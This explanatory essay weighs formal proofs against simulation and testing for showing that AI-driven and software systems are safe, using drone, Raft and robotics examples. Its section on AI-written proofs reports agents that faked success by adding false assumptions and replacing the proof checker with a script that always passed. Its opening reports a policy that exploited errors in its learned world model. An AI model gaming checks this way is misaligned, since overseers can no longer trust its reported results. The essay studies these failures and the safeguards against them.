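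In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight, then measured it in the real game. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then collapsed to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. None of the quantities measured inside the model, such as the reward and the number of deaths, tracked the collapse. In the real game, the heroes had almost stopped fighting. The model gave too much reward for safe activities, and the training also penalised deaths, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy.

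The early model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on its training data, but on the final policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times the actual number, an error in the policy's favour. Retraining the model on games the policy had played reduced the error to within 16%. Kieto also stopped penalising deaths and kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. The policy then won 70% of its games on one side of the map. It won none on the other side, but the opponent also won none on that side when it played against itself.

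These figures come from one project on one game, so they may not carry over to other systems. But a proof about the policy inside the early model would have been another measurement made inside that model, and such measurements did not reflect the collapse.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), Dann, Mansour and Mohri found the same problem in standard control tasks. For each task, they learned a simulator from a million steps, trained a new policy only in that simulator and tested it in the original task. When they used an ordinary method to learn the simulator, the policy failed in three of four tasks.

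Their remedy resembles falsification, but it searches for errors in the model instead of failures of the system. One program looks for behaviour that leads to states where the simulator predicts badly, and the simulator then learns from new data collected there. Policies trained in the improved simulators came close to the best possible results in all four tasks. The method needs access to the real environment, so a drone would have to fly in the conditions that the model predicts worst. In these experiments, another computer simulation stood in for the real environment.

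*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the problem is hard to rule out in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. If the designer can adjust the policy continuously, every model that does not rank all policies correctly is exploitable, apart from trivial cases where all policies are equally good. The theorem shows only that such a pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and an optimiser may never find them.

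The paper also bounds the size of the reversal. If one policy earns more than another in the model but less in reality, the two gaps cannot both exceed roughly H²δ, where δ is the model's error per step, H is the approximate number of steps planned over, and each step earns at most 1. With δ = 0.00001 and H = 1,000, that is 10 out of a possible 1,000, or 1%, which matches the bound for the drone.

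Planning over a set of models can remove the incentive to exploit model errors, as long as the set contains the real world. Some methods go further and treat any step that the data do not support as a failure, so the planner avoids it. Dann and colleagues object that robust control methods often need a known set of models, which nobody has when the model is learned from data. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, recommends combining several precautions, including cautious use of uncertain predictions, new real data and independent evaluation in the physical world.

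### Bugs in the assumptions of verified software

Software should be the easiest case, because its surroundings are mostly other software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The bugs were found by testing and reading the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

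"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. In each case, the proof relied on a false assumption.

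The study supports the critics, since users of these systems could have taken "verified" to mean that such failures were impossible. It also shows that the proofs helped testers know where to look, because the bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code that the proofs depended on, mostly where verified and unverified code met. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for these places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

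### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed has to work for AI systems that act in the physical world, where the assumptions are much harder to check. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any guarantee will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that even perfect rules would need detailed data about the initial state, such as the condition of a patient's body, which nobody can collect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes Dickson's objections at length.

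Dickson's main example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but considers it unrealistic to expect proofs that a DNA synthesiser or a drone will never cause harm. A user would also need some way to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

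Hatfield-Dodds (2024), drawing on long experience with software testing, makes a related argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who offers a proof relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world, so he says of the original problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. On DNA synthesis, he says that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that proving a sequence safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He still considers formal verification useful as part of a wider set of methods.

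Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They answer that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. For example, a critic can dispute a written assumption that dropouts are independent, but may never notice the same assumption inside a large simulator. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers simulation, but a weaker one to someone who prefers real-world tests, which need no model of the system's surroundings. Such tests do assume that future conditions will resemble past ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how that could fail: people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

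They also argue that an AI system could be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible for the verifier too. But the AI system needs to predict only the results of its own plan, while the verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people cannot check.

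The reply to Dickson emphasizes over-approximation more. A model that can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees does not have to predict the exact temperature. Likewise, it might be possible to show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none of them lets the virus in. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

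This answers Dickson's demand for complete initial data, but the claim about viruses is a biological assumption that someone has to establish. The guarantee would also cover less than "safe" implies, since a virus that destroys crops could pass. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations of this kind are feasible. No one has yet produced a useful one for a system as complex as a human body.

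The same commenter supports monitoring systems while they run, but considers monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the guarantee depends on the model, which a monitor like Fulton and Platzer's can partly check. If the drone's operator grounds the fleet at the first repeated dropout, false alarms will be rare, because the independent model predicts a repeat in about one in 1,000 missions. In the rain, the first repeat would come within a few missions. However, that series of dropouts would still have a one in four chance of ending in a collision, unless the drone could land within two steps.

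The reply also suggests proving safety only for short periods and switching to a simpler backup controller when the next period cannot be proved safe. This stops errors in the predicted position from building up, because each new proof can start from a fresh measurement. The approach does not protect against sudden faults that the model leaves out. A propeller fault with a probability of 0.00001 per step has about a 1% chance of occurring over 1,000 steps, however many proofs cover them.

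The two sides partly agree on where the approach is useful. The reply concedes that it does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, but recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. They disagree most about systems such as DNA synthesisers, for which someone would have to find a set of models wide enough to include the real world but narrow enough to allow a useful proof.

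## Choosing between a detailed simulator and a provable model

The drone's five-state model is small enough for both simulation and proof. For a machine that steers by camera or handles soft objects, an engineer often has a detailed simulator that is too complex for any prover and a simpler, provable model that omits some details. The simulation results and the proof then apply to different models, so she has to ask how closely each one matches the real world.

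### Why a proof often needs a simpler model

A simulator only has to produce the next state, so it can include contact physics, rendered images or a large neural network. A prover has to bound everything each component could do. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that no analytical model turns the state of a complex scene into an image. Researchers therefore train a network, called a surrogate, to generate the image a camera would produce in each state. They then verify the controller with the surrogate in place of the camera.

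A simpler model is not always less accurate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. An earlier surrogate for colour images had 3.86 million parameters, and the verification problem did not fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor. The paper's replacement had 29,000 parameters and reproduced unseen images more accurately, although the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

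The network that reads the images was harder to simplify. The original used attention, which verifiers can bound only loosely. In about 10 GPU-hours, the tool verified 10 small regions of starting states with that network and 120 with a smaller network of a simpler type. But the smaller network misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the original. A team that insisted on a proof might end up using the less accurate network in its cars.

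Models of software also leave things out. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that gaps between model and code are common in systems that run on several computers. In ZooKeeper, one of these systems, an indivisible step of the protocol becomes several concurrent operations in the code. A model of the protocol alone cannot show a bug that depends on the order of those operations.

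### Which model gives the lower bound

Suppose the failure probability in the detailed simulator differs from the real one by at most e, and from the one in the simple model by at most g. After N simulator runs without a failure, the real failure probability is at most 3/N + e at 95% confidence. If a proof shows that the failure probability in the simple model is at most b, the real one is at most b + g + e. The proof therefore gives a smaller upper bound when b + g is less than 3/N.

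Suppose the drone's detailed simulator takes a minute per mission. In 10,000 machine-hours, the engineer can run 600,000 missions. If none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability, 3/N, is five in a million. The certificate for the five-state model gives b = one in a billion, so the proof gives a tighter bound if g is below about five in a million.

The 600,000 missions also contain evidence about g. If the sensor behaves as the simple model assumes, they include about 600,000 dropouts and 600 cases of two in a row, but probably at most one case of three in a row. The engineer can show that a second dropout follows a first at most 0.11% of the time. If none of the 600 pairs led to a third dropout, she can show that a third follows a second at most 0.5% of the time. She has no useful data on what follows a third dropout, so she must use a limit of 1 for that step. With about one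 series of dropouts per mission, the product of these limits is between five and six in a million, which is no better than the bound from clean runs.

If she can argue that a third or fourth dropout is no more likely than a second, the limit falls to 0.0011³, or 1.3 in a billion. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the argument about the sensor. She could instead force dropouts in the simulator and watch what follows, which takes very little computing. But if rain causes the real dropouts, forcing them in dry weather doesn't reproduce the conditions in which they occur.

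A detailed simulator may be further from reality than a simple model. It may use only one formula for rain, while a proof over a set of models can cover every repeat probability up to some limit.

### Testing whether the simulator leaves the proved model

If the simple model allows every step the simulator can take (an over-approximation), a proof that the simple model never fails also applies to the simulator. The engineer can test this condition by checking, after each simulated step, whether the simple model allows it.

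This test does not give a better bound by itself. If none of M runs leaves the simple model, the probability of a departure is at most 3/M per run. The same bound applies to failure, because any failure requires a departure. But those M runs also contained no failures, so the rule of three gives 3/M without the proof.

The combination is useful because departures from the simple model are often much more common than failures. Suppose the model assumes that wind moves the drone at most 10 centimetres per step, but gusts in the simulator move it 12 centimetres in one run out of 100. A few hundred runs will almost certainly reveal the mistake, even if it causes a collision only once in a million missions. A falsification tool can also use the distance to the 10-centimetre limit to guide its search. The engineer can reuse the tested model for other controllers, as long as they keep the drone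 in states that her tests covered.

### Proving a small backup controller

The engineer can also limit the proof to a small part of the system that prevents accidents. Suppose a monitor counts the drone's dropouts and, after two in a row, hands control to a backup that brings the drone to a hover within one step. If a hovering drone cannot collide, four dropouts in a row are harmless. The proof doesn't depend on the dropout probability, and it holds for any main controller, even a huge neural network, because the backup overrides it.

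If dropouts cluster, the drone stops more often, but it stays safe. Two dropouts in a row interrupt about one mission in 1,000 if dropouts are independent, and about 39% of missions in the rain described earlier. A few hundred simulated missions are enough to discover a rate that high. The engineer still has to test whether the real drone stops within one step and whether wind can push it into something while it hovers. Both tests are short, so she can repeat them many times.

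### Checking a formal model against recorded runs

For software, engineers can use trace validation to compare a formal model with the program itself. The program records what it does during a run, and a checker looks for a behaviour of the model that matches the record. If no behaviour matches, either the program or the model is wrong.

Raft is a protocol that lets several computers agree on the same sequence of commands even if some of them crash. Researchers proved it correct long ago, but Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested. Programmers often change the protocol to make it faster or add features, and the proof does not cover these changes.

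Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a November 2026 attempt to close this gap for two widely used libraries, etcd-raft and HashiCorp Raft. Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and wrote models in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. People reviewed the safety properties, decided which features to include and made one refinement by hand. The team then alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models.

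The team fixed the bugs and refined the models until it could prove the models safe and every recorded test run conformed to them. The proofs establish Raft's main guarantees, for example that two computers never apply different commands at the same position in the sequence. They apply to the repaired designs, and cover only the features included in the models.

The link between model and code still depends on testing. Kuppe notes in *Trace Validation* that the method checks only some of the program's possible executions. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound on the chance that a run departs from the model, but only under the conditions that the tester generates.

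Trace validation can take little time. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025), a blog post about a Microsoft system, reports that engineers applied it to one specification in about a week of work and found a bug. Changing the search order cut the time to check one trace from an hour to under a second. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, describes running such checks on live systems at the software company Datadog, where they revealed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. Engineers don't have to guess a sampling distribution for live runs, because the runs come from conditions that users create.

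### Learned world models as test simulators

Robotics researchers increasingly test controllers, which they call policies, inside learned world models that predict what the robot's camera would show after each action. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' scores in its learned simulator and their scores on a real-robot leaderboard. The comparison took about 100 GPU-hours. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88.

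These correlations show that learned simulators can rank policies well, but a safety claim needs the failure rate itself. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes simulators that often show a robot picking up an object when the grasp failed. A line fitted to their results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. The paper's own simulator reduced the average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A seven-point error may not matter to someone choosing the best of several unreliable policies, but it is far too large to support a claim that the failure probability is one in a million.

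The errors also tend to make policies look better than they are. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same with both simulators it tested, though it used only five real trials for each policy and task.

If a simulator shows a fraction h of real failures as successes, N runs without a failure put an upper bound of 3/(N(1 − h)) on the real failure probability. When h is one half, this bound is twice what it would be if h were zero. But if the simulator always shows one kind of failure as a success, as with the drone's faulty oracle, more runs will not reveal it. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that even the ranking of policies may be wrong for a policy unlike those used to tune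 the simulator.

Verification against learned models has begun on small problems. In the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 47% of the cells safe and found crashes in 35%. Nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed. Most of the crashes provide little information about the controller, because in about 32% of the starting states the car is too close to the obstacle for any controller to stop it in time, given that it can slow by at most 7.9 m/s each second.

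Random sampling found most of the failures. Verification added a proof that in 47% of cells, no lighting or weather within the model's ranges causes a crash, even if it changes with every image. The proof covers only the surrogate, which learned from a driving simulator's images and has no formal connection to a real camera. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that researchers should learn models that can be formally analyzed from the start and measure the error of the simplification.

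### What ARIA has funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on provable models. Dalrymple (2023) argued in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that testing would not be reliable enough to certify AI systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience. This argument led to ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theory teams are developing ways to represent different kinds of uncertainty, so that formal models can over-approximate many real domains.

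ARIA has since cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million went to modelling and proof tools instead. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where a formal model can describe the system much more precisely than it could describe a power grid. The plan leaves open how fast the methods can spread to other domains.

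For physical systems, ARIA suggests certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. It also calls for continued testing of the model alongside the proof, by checking during operation whether observations still fit the model.

### What AI-written proofs cost and what they leave to people

Until recently, the effort of writing a proof often decided this choice. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) writes that TLA+ users could either prove a design correct or use a model checker to get perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort. The model checker covers only small configurations, such as three servers. According to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), almost everyone chose model checking until AI systems learned to write proofs in 2026.

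*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could prove 70 difficult properties of real system designs. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. In separate work, agents proved properties of several database logging designs that had no earlier proof. A team can now reasonably attempt a proof early, but its schedule should not depend on the proof succeeding.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs easy to produce because a checker rejects any invalid attempt. But the checker needs protection. In the LongCat case, Cheng and colleagues caught agents adding a false assumption, relying on an unproved lemma and replacing the checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers now trace every lemma and recheck each proof in a clean environment with the original files.

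Model checkers have bugs too. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) describes a program that generates random specifications, runs the two main TLA+ model checkers on them and compares the results.

People still have to check the definitions, the world model and the tools. Keles contrasts this with a bug report, which a person can review and understand directly. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Experts may therefore do more good by checking whether the model fits the world than by writing proofs.

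### A decision procedure

An engineer with a model and a simulation record can work through these steps in order:

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down what counts as a failure, how long a mission lasts, the conditions of use and the highest acceptable failure probability.
2. **Compute the bound already earned.** For N independent clean runs, this is 3/N at 95% confidence, plus whatever the model error may add.
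3. **Run a rare-event search.** Steer the simulation towards failure for a few hours or days. If this finds an unacceptable failure, repair the system before paying for a proof.
4. **Ask who selected the system and who may attack it.** If the developer chose it for its record, correct the bound or draw fresh runs. If an opponent can choose the conditions, the claim needs a proof or an exhaustive check.
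5. **Estimate the model error.** Where possible, test single components against real data instead of whole missions.
6. **Spend on the largest term.** If it is sampling error, buy more runs when they are cheap and attempt a proof when they are not. If it is model error, collect real data or change the design so that the doubtful assumption no longer matters. Then recalculate.

### The drone under two budgets

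Suppose the drone is allowed to collide in at most one mission in 100,000, including missions in rain, and nobody is expected to jam it. The team tested 100 controllers on 3,000 simulated missions each and kept one that had no collisions. It then flew that controller on 300 real missions, all in dry weather, without a collision. Because the team chose the controller from 100 candidates based on these simulations, the simulated missions support an upper bound of only 0.0025 on its collision probability in the simulator. The real flights support an upper bound of 0.01 in dry weather.

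An engineer with a small budget has a week and one computer. She runs 500 steered missions in the detailed simulator, which takes about eight hours. About 110 of them reach three dropouts in a row, so those missions also test the five-state model's assumption that this controller survives them. She then records 300,000 sensor readings in the rain, which takes about another eight hours at ten readings a second.

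If none of the roughly 300 dropouts repeats, the chance of a collision from four dropouts in a row is at most one in a million, under the same assumption about later dropouts as before. If half of them repeat, she should add the hovering backup. In either case, other causes could still produce a collision in one mission out of 100, even if rain does not make them more likely. That is 1,000 times the target, so a better proof about the sensor would not help.

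With a large budget, the team has 10,000 computers and 100 drones for a month. The computers could run 432 million detailed missions and lower the limit on simulated failures to seven in a billion, but these runs would not reveal faults that the simulator leaves out. If each drone flies ten missions a day in all permitted weather, the fleet completes 30,000 flights. If none failed, the limit on failures from other causes would be one in 10,000, which is still ten times the target.

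A parachute that opens when the drone loses control could close the gap. After 300 successful test deployments, the team can put an upper bound of 1% on the parachute's failure probability. The probability of a collision from other causes then falls to at most one in a million, as long as the faults that disable the drone do not also disable the parachute.

| Cause of collision | Limit after the small budget, if no dropout repeats | Limit after the large budget |
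|---|---|---|
| Four dropouts in a row | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Everything else | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Total | about 1 in 100 | about 2 in a million |

The total for the large budget depends on three measured limits, for repeated dropouts, flights and parachute deployments. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so all three hold with at least 85% confidence. The weakest assumption is now that a third dropout is no more likely than a second. The team should therefore spend any remaining money on collecting more sensor data in heavy rain, or on the hovering backup, which would make the assumption unnecessary.
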